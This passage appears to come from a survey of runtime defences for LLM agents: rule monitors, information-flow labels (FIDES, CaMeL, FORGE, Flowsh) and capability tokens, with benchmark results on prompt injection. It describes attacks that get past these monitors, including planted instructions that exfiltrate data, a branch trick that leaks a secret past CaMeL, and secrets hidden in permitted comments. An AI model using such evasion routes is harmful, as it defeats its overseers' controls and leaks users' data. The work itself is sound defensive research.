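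With Agent-C, every run complied with the rules, compared with 77.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs and 83.7% of GPT-5's without it. The share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so part of this rise may reflect better compliance. Still, it shows that the agents could keep working after refusals.

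*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose rules use the temporal operators PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE, with optional time windows. Rule writers can limit each operator to events about the same order, customer or conversation. The monitor refuses a call if any information it needs is missing. The rules are programs in Lean, a language that can also be used to check mathematical proofs, and the developers proved that the monitor's decisions always match the meaning of the formulas. The proof doesn't cover whether the formulas match the company's written policy or whether the customer agreed to something.

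On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, agents without the LeanGuard monitor made at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed something, while agents with it made none. The monitor stopped 1,702 calls, but many were harmless failures, such as attempts to use tools that only the customer had. In 411 of the stopped calls, a required earlier step was missing, and 164 of those broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

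Agents did somewhat better when the monitor explained its refusals. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor, 68.9% when it reported only that the call had not gone through, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. They met the missing requirement and then completed the refused action 48 times with this explanation and 34 times without it.

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents in fields such as finance, travel and medicine:

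| | Without monitor | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks through the prompt | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Successful attacks through planted text | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In this test, the monitor let agents read data but not change it. Much of the protection came from this ban on changes, which an allow list could also express, and the ban also accounts for most of the lost tasks. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, agents still completed about 75% of them, while the success rate of attacks through the prompt fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Attacks whose harm was in the agent's written reply were much harder to stop. In customer service and travel, they succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

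## Information-flow control: following data through the steps

A flag that blocks outside mail once the agent has opened a confidential file also blocks a harmless note about lunch. Information-flow control instead tracks the file's contents. Every piece of data carries a label recording who may read it or how trustworthy its source is, and whatever the agent makes from the data inherits the label. Before a message goes out, the monitor checks the message's label against its recipients.

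### Labels and how they combine

The systems for agents build on a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. The model uses a set of labels with an order and a join. Computer scientists call this structure a lattice. The order, written x ⊑ y, means that data labelled x may flow to a place labelled y. The join, written x ⊔ y, is the lowest label at or above both x and y. Anything made from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels.

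Labels can protect confidentiality or integrity, and *SPA* (2026) traces each use to an older security model. The Bell–LaPadula model covers confidentiality, so sensitive data may reach only those authorized to receive it, while the Biba model covers integrity, so untrustworthy data must not influence actions that need reliable input.

One kind of confidentiality label that Costa and colleagues describe is the set of people who may read the data. Only someone who may read both of two documents may read a text derived from both, so the join is the intersection of the two sets:

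```
{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}
```

A briefing that draws on both documents may go only to B and C, because A is not allowed to read one of them and D is not allowed to read the other. A label that permits a smaller set of readers is higher, since it restricts the data more.

The simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and a mixture of the two is untrusted. A finer version lists everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such lists is their union, so the same two sets would give {A, B, C, D}. Any of the four could have influenced the briefing. Systems for agents usually attach both a confidentiality label and an integrity label.

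### The leak, one step at a time

In the leak, the assistant reads a confidential price file and mails a price to an outside customer. Suppose only staff may read the file. The confidentiality label then spreads like this:

| Step | Who may read the data |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a mail to the customer | Anyone |
| A tool returns the price file | Staff |
| The file enters the model's context | Staff |
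| The model writes the mail from that context | Staff |
| The monitor checks the recipient | The customer isn't staff: refuse |

If the user had dictated the price and the assistant had never opened the file, the same mail would have a label that lets anyone read it, and the monitor would allow it.

The monitor can't determine which parts of the context shaped the model's output, so it gives the output the label of the whole context. In this basic form, the label works much like a flag and would still block the note about lunch. Labels become more selective than a flag when the monitor also keeps data separate and labels each value, as the systems below do.

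The leak may also take more steps. The assistant could summarise the file, save the summary as a note, translate the note and paste the translation into a calendar invitation. A sequence rule that distinguished this from harmless activity would have to list each of these steps as a way of passing on the prices. With information-flow control, the company only has to label its sources and specify who can read each outgoing channel. The steps in between don't matter, as long as every tool passes labels on.

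The reason is that the join has three simple properties:

```
x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x
(x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z)
x ⊔ x = x
```

A result's label therefore depends only on which sources went into it, not on the order or number of steps. One rule can cover harmful combinations of steps of any length, including ones nobody has thought of, if the harm consists of data reaching the wrong person or influencing the wrong action. This may be why data-flow tracking held up better than checks on tool calls against ROGUE-AI's altered attacks.

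### FIDES: keeping untrusted text out of the model's context

Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES at Microsoft. It can check two basic policies before a tool call:

- Under the policy on consequential actions, the decision to make the call and the call's arguments must depend only on trusted data.
- Under the confidentiality policy, everyone who will receive the data must be among its permitted readers.

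The confidentiality policy alone doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage. Planted text could still trigger an email, but not one that reveals data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. A company can also require that at least one of the two policies hold. The assistant may then send confidential data to an outsider only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. This rule assumes that the user intended any such disclosure.

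An ordinary agent soon gets stuck under the policy on consequential actions. Once it has read one untrusted email, its whole context is untrusted, and the monitor refuses every later consequential call. FIDES avoids this by hiding data. If a tool result would raise the label of the context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To forward three emails to a colleague, the model can make these calls:

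```
read_emails(number=3)               result stored as #emails
send_message(to=colleague, message=#emails)
```

FIDES fills in the emails when the second call runs. The model never reads them, so text planted in them can't influence its choice of tool or recipient. The message is still untrusted, but a policy can allow an untrusted message while requiring a trusted recipient.

A model has to read the emails to summarise them. FIDES gives this job to a quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the model's answer in another variable. Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023. A planted instruction can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but it can't start a tool call.

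Sometimes the main model needs information from the data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and reveal that answer to the main model. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

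The format limits how much influence the untrusted text can have. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice among eight options carries at most three, and free text has no such limit. FIDES includes the format in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. An attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting, but couldn't use the answer to dictate a different action.

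### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take the calls an agent made in a run, and let g be their combined effect on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires the following for any two starting states d1 and d2:

```
if d1 and d2 have the same public data,
then g(d1) and g(d2) have the same public data
```

Changing only the secrets must therefore not affect what these calls write in public places. This rules out copying a secret into a public message, directly or through other values.

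The definition holds the calls fixed, but a real agent may choose its calls after reading a secret. Suppose the assistant has a public newsletter stored in a variable and sends it only if a confidential file says that a merger is off. The newsletter's label lets anyone read it, but a recipient who knows this condition learns that the merger is off when the newsletter arrives. Explicit secrecy permits such indirect flows. Ruling them out would require noninterference, a stricter property that in practice would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret.

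### How FIDES performed

On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either, once they had excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. The cost in completed tasks varied widely when there was no attack:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
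|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered some of the lost tasks everywhere except in travel, where the policies rarely hindered the ordinary agent and GPT-4o had trouble using variables correctly. On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1 model. Some failures were unavoidable because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

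The absence of successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues knew which fields the AgentDojo attacks used and marked those as untrusted, while a company has to assign labels without knowing where attacks will come from. The test also left out fixed answer formats, which few of the tasks needed.

### CaMeL: a program with tags on its values

FIDES lets the model plan as it goes. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the main model writes the whole plan before any tool runs, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. It sees only trusted text, such as the user's request, and produces a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, and a quarantined model handles any text that needs reading. A plan to message Bob might look like this:

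```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Text planted in the channel can change a value in this program, though it can't add a line. If an attacker posts a false address for Bob, the program sends the message to the attacker even though its code is correct.

CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter carries the tags along as the program computes new values. Each tool can have a policy, a Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their tags and decides whether to allow the call. In this example, the policy could refuse any address that came from a public channel. CaMeL's designers call the tags "capabilities", but the tags only describe values, whereas a capability in the older sense is a reference that lets its holder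 use a resource.

CaMeL also tracks some indirect flows. If a program sends a mail only when a secret bank balance is above a threshold, CaMeL blocks the mail even if its text is harmless. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that a program can get around this with a classic trick, which in outline works like this:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
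if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("someone@example.com", "rich!")
```

When the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL raises a variable's tag only on the branch that runs, so `rich` still counts as public and the program sends the mail. When the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no mail, so the recipient learns whether the balance is above the threshold. An attacker would first have to get the main model to write these lines, which is hard because that model doesn't read untrusted data.

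Garby and colleagues found another leak in CaMeL, in the loop that restarts a failed program. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether the policy blocks it, and because CaMeL doesn't track the loop, repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Their system labels every value and comes with computer-checked proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate.

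*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks across all of AgentDojo under a strict policy. It also notes that using two models adds delay and expense. *ToolFence* (2026) likewise found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

### Tags that don't survive a handover

Labels also have to stay attached to data when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to mail the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the text as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as instructions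 from its user and mailed the data to the outside address.

Their fix gives each handover two channels. Instructions go through one, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool result. Data goes through the other and keeps its tags. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models and no data policies switched on:

| | Successful attacks, average | GPT-4.1 |
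|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | 36.1% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL with tags kept across handovers | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents exploited a handover. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL would protect it against stronger attacks.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Keeping tags across handovers lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two.

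### FORGE: a graph of influences

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE that works with existing agents and doesn't require a special planner. It records each message, tool call and tool result as an event and links two events whenever one may have influenced the other. A policy in Datalog can then ask about everything that led up to a proposed action. This one refuses a harmful send:

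```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Because this rule refers to itself, it follows chains of dependencies of any length. The rules for secrets work the same way. The last line refuses an action if it sends something outside, may have been influenced by untrusted text, and may contain a secret. When an agent reads a vendor's document and an internal file and then proposes sending an email outside, the email depends on both, so FORGE refuses it.

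If the assistant leaks the price file by mistake, without having read anything untrusted, the mail meets only two of the conditions, so FORGE lets it through. Deleting `Tainted(a)` from the last line would stop this leak too, but it would also prevent the user from deliberately sending confidential data to an outsider.

The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. If one agent reads a secret and another then sends an email, the sequence looks like a leak in a chronological log, even if the two never communicated. If they didn't, the graph has no path from the secret to the email. Rules can also require an approval somewhere among the events that led to an action. In a drug-safety system with five agents, a supervisor had to approve each agent's access to a database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 answers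 were correct either way.

For a single agent, however, the graph spreads labels as widely as a context label does, because each message the model writes depends on everything in its history. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a different policy for AgentDojo. It asks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether the recipient or target came from an acceptable source, so an action can go ahead even after the agent has read untrusted text. They compared this provenance policy with FIDES's label policy, using GPT-4o and repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results:

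| | Harmless runs completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool list chosen for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's label policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two policies were about equally secure, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because both policies ran on AgentDojo's built-in agent rather than the FIDES planner that hides data in variables. With that planner, FIDES averaged about 50% across the four settings in Costa and colleagues' test. The provenance policy also takes more work to write, since its author has to decide which sources are acceptable for individual actions and arguments.

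### When labels spread too far

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until they block useful work. Suppose the assistant reads a personnel file that only Mia and Tom may see and then a contract that only Tom and Priya may see. From then on, it can write only to Tom. If it next reads a file that Tom may not see, it can no longer write to anyone.

This problem is called label creep, and it follows from the definition of the join, which can only add restrictions. *APPA* (2026) proves a version of this for agents and calls it "collapse". In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce label creep. They ran random tasks of up to 20 tool calls on simulated teams, without a language model, and counted the calls that brought in sensitive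 data or were made by an agent already exposed to it.

Teams did better when their agents could communicate directly, because each intermediary that passes on sensitive data picks up its label. The share of affected calls fell as connections became denser (correlation −0.96). Adding agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialists, but in fully connected teams the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even with the ideal arrangement for each task, many calls still carried the sensitive label. A real monitor would allow some of those calls, so the count overstates the lost work, but it shows that rearranging the agents isn't enough to solve the problem.

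One remedy is to let labels become less restrictive again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which permits a specific release of sensitive data, from endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. A finance director might declassify one price list for one customer. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit command that an auditor can find in the program, and prove that endorsing data doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

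Information-flow control still requires a decision about what to release. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. Leakage was very low in the paper's tests, but the guarantee depends on that model making the comparison correctly.

Finer tracking avoids some unnecessary labels. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that several of them helped develop. It finds the messages that influenced a model's answer, generates a new answer from those messages alone, and gives the new answer only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. A policy could then ignore influence below a threshold, though someone would have to choose that threshold.

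Quarantined models limit the spread of sensitive or untrusted data by keeping it out of the main model's context. They usually have no tools, so they can do less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the isolated agent keep its tools and uses labels to restrict its calls after it reads untrusted data.

### Labels for shell commands

Labels are harder to track when an agent uses a command line, because a single command can run other programs, open hundreds of files and contact servers that don't appear in its text. In an example from *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to compare a confidential project with published work. One downloaded paper contains instructions to install a comparison program and run it on the project's design document, which the program sends to an attacker.

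Their system, Flowsh, doesn't try to predict what a command will do. It runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts. The command's label is the join of everything that may have influenced it:

```
label(command) = agent's context ⊔ arguments
                 ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted
```

Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command finishes. If the policy allows the changes, Flowsh applies them, and otherwise it asks the user. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it and blocks any that would break the policy. The agent can then ask the user for permission to try again.

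Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so a summary that the agent saves today keeps its restrictions next week. If the monitor instead used a flag that it cleared after each run, the record of where the summary came from would be lost.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox on office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, using the model GPT-6.2 Sol. In the first four rows below, an ideal approver denied every request that an attack had influenced and approved the rest. In the last two rows, no approver was available.

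| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approval requests per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Office tasks completed, no approver | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Successful attacks, no approver | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

The attacks were a worst case in which the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the planted text. Flowsh's protection therefore didn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

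Fewer permission requests should help. According to Anthropic, users approve about 93% of the requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. But Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether real users make better decisions with Flowsh.

Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Some of its restrictions are broader than necessary. It uses one label for the whole command, so if the command opens a confidential file at the end, the files it wrote at the beginning are restricted too. Each shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds in Flowsh, compared with 61 to 78 in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

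### The seven cases

Labels can stop the leak, even when it passes through several tools or agents, unless the user requests the leak. For example, if a company lets trusted users send confidential data outside, a trusted employee can ask the assistant to mail the customer list to a competitor, and the email will pass every label check.

Labels help prevent the forbidden act only if the account number came from a source the policy marks as untrusted. A banned account may also appear in the company's own supplier list, so the company still needs a rule that names the account.

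An integrity policy blocks a deletion prompted by a stranger's email, but not one that the model proposes after misreading its user, because labels alone don't show whether anyone approved the deletion. FORGE can handle the second case because its rules can check whether the events that led to the call include an approval to delete that record.

Labels cannot track the running total because joining a label with itself gives the same label (x ⊔ x = x), so ten transfers of 900 have the same joined label as one. Costa and colleagues note that a monitor can check labels together with rules about earlier actions, but a counter would then enforce the cap, rather than the labels.

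The missing follow-up involves no forbidden flow. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies can't naturally express a duty to follow up, because CaMeL checks each call against them at the moment the program makes it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the program before it runs and can reject a plan if any path through it leaves a duty unfulfilled.

The hidden reason is an indirect flow through the choice of slots, which explicit secrecy leaves open.

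The harmful message may contain a wrong dose that the assistant took from a trusted company file and sent, as the user asked, to a colleague who is allowed to read that file. The labels give the monitor no reason to block it. If the dose came from an untrusted web page, an integrity policy could block the message, but it would also block correct advice from the same page.

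## Capabilities: limiting what an agent can reach

Capability security limits which resources an agent can refer to before it proposes an action, whereas a monitor using lists, histories or labels judges the action afterward. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. CaMeL uses the same word for its tags, which are different. An agent without a capability for the payroll database can't send it a request, even if something it read or someone else persuaded it to try.

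### References and access lists

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* works from the original capability model, a 1966 design for shared computers. The system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. A program refers to an object by the position of its entry in the list, so it cannot refer to one that has no entry.

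Most systems today attach the list to the resource instead, as an access list of who may use it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe both arrangements with one table, which for two office agents might look like this:

| | Price file | Payroll | Outside mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | | | send |
| Finance agent | read | read, write | |

A row of an access matrix resembles a capability list, and a column resembles an access list. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call the equivalence of the two a myth, even though they seem to hold the same information. Under an access list, a program must name the resource separately, for example with a file name, and anyone can write down a name. The system then looks up who is asking, so the program never chooses which of its rights to use. Miller and colleagues call this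 ambient authority.

Two commands for copying a file show the difference. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file its user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. `cat` needs access only to those two files, although on today's systems it still runs with all the user's rights.

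### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT, so the company let it write to any file in STAT's directory. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL.

Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered BILL, the file that held the billing records. The operating system allowed the compiler to open BILL for writing because the compiler had the right to do so, and the debugging output replaced the records.

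The compiler had one set of rights from its user and another from Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy therefore calls it a confused deputy. Having the compiler check file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because BILL wasn't the only sensitive file and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two.

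With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT, and the user would supply a reference to the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no reference to BILL to supply.

An agent that holds its user's full credentials is in the same position as the compiler. It may use the user's right to pay to send money to an account number from a stranger's email. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised, so an attacker's account number passes if it has the right format. The title's "capability gates" are lists of allowed tools, which are much coarser than a capability to pay one supplier.

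If the payment tool accepted only references to approved suppliers, the agent couldn't use it to pay an account number planted in an email. Hardy's solution only partly carries over to agents, because a compiler's code fixes which reference serves which purpose, while a language model chooses each time. An agent with references to two suppliers could still follow a planted instruction to pay the wrong one.

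### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can bring about through others. Suppose a scheduling agent has no access to payroll but can message the finance agent, which does. If the finance agent answers questions about salaries, the scheduling agent has the authority to learn them without permission to read payroll.

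An audit of permissions would miss indirect access. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. The list would omit anyone who reached the object through an intermediary, even when the intermediary was a sensible precaution.

Working out an agent's exact authority requires knowing how every intermediary behaves. It is easier to find an upper limit by assuming that each one passes on whatever it can, which is reasonable for language models that read email from strangers.

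### A bound on every sequence

In Miller and Shapiro's model, an object can get a reference only by starting with it, by creating the object it refers to, or by receiving it in a message. To send a reference, an object must already hold both that reference and one to the recipient. A message can therefore add a direct link between objects already connected by a chain of references, but it can't connect two separate groups. By induction, groups that are separate at the start stay separate after any number of steps.

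This is a strong guarantee against harmful combinations of steps. A rule about sequences has to describe the dangerous ones, but here the policy author describes only the starting references. If no chain of references leads to a resource, no sequence of permitted steps can reach it. For example, a company could have one agent work with confidential prices and another write to customers, with no chain of references connecting them. The first agent then can't leak prices through the second.

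The guarantee covers only connections in the model. A shared notes folder or a tool that opens any web address connects the two agents. Miller and Shapiro also leave out covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of actions.

Sometimes a company wants a one-way connection, such as one that carries customers' orders to the pricing agent but lets nothing back. Miller and Shapiro build one from two small objects that share a stored number, which one object can only write and the other can only read. Critics had long claimed that capability systems couldn't enforce such a policy, citing a 1984 argument by Earl Boebert. In Boebert's scenario, the sender passes its own right to write through the channel, and the recipient uses it to send secrets back. Miller and Shapiro's channel prevents this because it carries only numbers, not capabilities. Miller and colleagues add that nearly all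 capability systems keep data and capabilities apart.

The same reasoning applies to software from strangers. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, reports that skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular agent program, run with all the agent's system privileges. The firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 listed there at the time. In a capability system, a new skill would start with only the references its installer gave it. Bhardwaj states a theorem that a skill can never gain more authority than its declared capabilities lead to. However, a skill that declares access to both files and the network could still steal the files.

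### Passing on less

When an agent delegates part of a task, it should pass on only the rights that part requires. This is called attenuation. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, describe a user who asks for the salary of a project's leader. A coordinating agent gives part of the work to a manager agent, which in turn asks a database agent to look up the project. In many current systems, all three would receive the user's full access token. In CAPMAS, each one adds a restriction before passing the token on:

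| Holder | Restrictions |
|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | This request only |
| Manager agent | This request only, project data only |
| Database agent | This request only, project data only, reading only |

If the database agent's model mistakenly issues a command to delete the project, the token doesn't cover it. No agent can remove a restriction, because of how the system computes each token's signature:

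```
sig0 = HMAC(secret, "request=123")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0,   "domain=projects")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1,   "operation=read")
```

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. Each token contains its restrictions and only the latest code. The manager agent has `sig1`, so it can add "operation=read" and compute `sig2` without contacting a server. The database agent has only `sig2`, so it can't compute `sig1`, which it would need to remove the last restriction. The server that issued the first token has the secret, so it can check a token by recomputing the whole chain of codes.

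Tallam (2026) expresses the principle as an intersection in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. If the three agents hold the sets of rights C1, C2 and C3, the last agent in the chain can use only the rights in C1 ∩ C2 ∩ C3. Adding another agent can never enlarge this set.

Attenuation only narrows an existing token, so a system needs another way to choose the first token's rights. CAPMAS compares the user's question with descriptions of all available rights and selects the closest matches. In tests, this method selected all the required rights about 90% of the time and removed 99.5% of the unnecessary rights that agents would have had with the user's full token. When the selection omits a necessary right, the agents can't finish the task.

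### Taking access back

Capability systems can revoke access, though some researchers concluded they couldn't because nobody else can remove a capability once an agent holds it. The standard method, which David Redell described in 1974, uses an intermediary. Instead of a direct reference to the calendar, the user gives the assistant a reference to a forwarder that passes each request on to the calendar. The user keeps a switch that makes the forwarder drop its reference to the calendar. Once the user flips the switch, the assistant still holds its capability, but its requests no longer reach the calendar. If the assistant gave the capability to a helper, the helper loses access too.

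*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) combines revocation and attenuation in a monitor for teams of agents. Each capability specifies its holder, a purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times agents may delegate it. A delegated capability can't exceed its parent in any of these respects. Revoking a capability also revokes everything derived from it, so a worker that resumes after the user has cancelled the task can do nothing.

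In one example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the coordinating agent asks a worker to format it. The worker receives a capability that lets it send the text only to the user, as a reply. The contract contains a planted instruction to send its clauses to an outside web address. The worker has no capability for that address, and it can't create a helper that has one.

Tran-Truong and colleagues first gave two small open models 45 tasks with planted instructions. The models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. This mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the attacks asked for things outside the agent's rights. A second test of 26 attacks included many that stayed within those rights:

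| Monitor | Attacks that leaked data, of 26 | Harmless actions blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Allow list of destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Data labels | 3 | 0 |
| Search of outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better against leaks than a plain allow list. It did better on ten other attempts, in which a worker either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The allow list permitted all ten, and DelegateGuard permitted none.

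All three of DelegateGuard's leaks occurred in code review, where the worker's job was to post comments that outsiders could read, and it put the secret in a comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every monitor whose decisions don't depend on a message's content or length. If such a monitor permits a harmless comment, it must also permit a comment containing a secret when the worker, purpose, operation, destination and declared labels are the same. Labels didn't help here because the untrusted worker declared them itself.

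The protection also depends on what the first capability allows. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to it for convenience, 30 of the original 45 attacks succeeded. Most other mistakes were harmless or made the capability too strict. For instance, leaving out a necessary operation blocked all 45 benign runs.

### Counts and prerequisites

A plain capability works any number of times, so it can't limit a total. A wrapper object can. Here is one for the user's spending cap:

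```
purse:
    remaining = 5000
    pay(payee, amount):
        if 0 < amount <= remaining:
            remaining = remaining - amount
            bank.pay(payee, amount)
        else:
            refuse
```

The assistant holds a reference to the purse but none to the bank, so every payment counts toward the cap.

Prerequisites can work in a similar way. When a manager approves the deletion of record 17, the approval creates an object that can delete record 17 once, after which the object drops its reference to the record. The assistant has nothing to call until the manager approves, and it can't use the approval for another record or a second deletion, so no monitor has to match approvals with requests.

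It is debatable whether the capability language expresses these rules. The references determine only that the assistant can reach the bank only through the purse. They don't contain the number 5,000, and a programmer could remove the cap by editing one line of code without changing any reference. The cap is therefore in the wrapper's code, which works like the spending counter in a stateful monitor, and the capability ensures that the assistant can't bypass the wrapper.

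Miller and Shapiro would probably object to this division. They argue that security policy always emerges from permissions and program behaviour together, and that one layer's behaviour becomes a basic permission for the layer above. For the assistant, "may spend up to 5,000" is simply a permission it holds. This is a good reason to build systems this way, but someone who wants to check the cap still has to read the wrapper's code.

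Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, let authors declare some of these limits. A shortened version of their rule for payments is:

```
grant send_money {
    requires: [get_balance]
    ttl: 30s
    budget: 1
    bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

When the agent proposes a payment, a policy engine checks it and issues a signed token that is good for one call within 30 seconds. The agent must already hold a valid token for looking up the balance, and the recipient can't come only from untrusted text. A gateway checks the token before the call reaches the bank.

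The author writes the limits declaratively, and the gateway counts the calls. However, `budget` limits the number of calls, not the amount of money, so it can't express the cap of 5,000. AgentCap also requires each delegated token's budget to be no larger than its parent's. That rule alone would let an agent with a budget of one give two helpers a budget of one each, so limiting the total requires all of them to share a counter.

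Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of planted instructions. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
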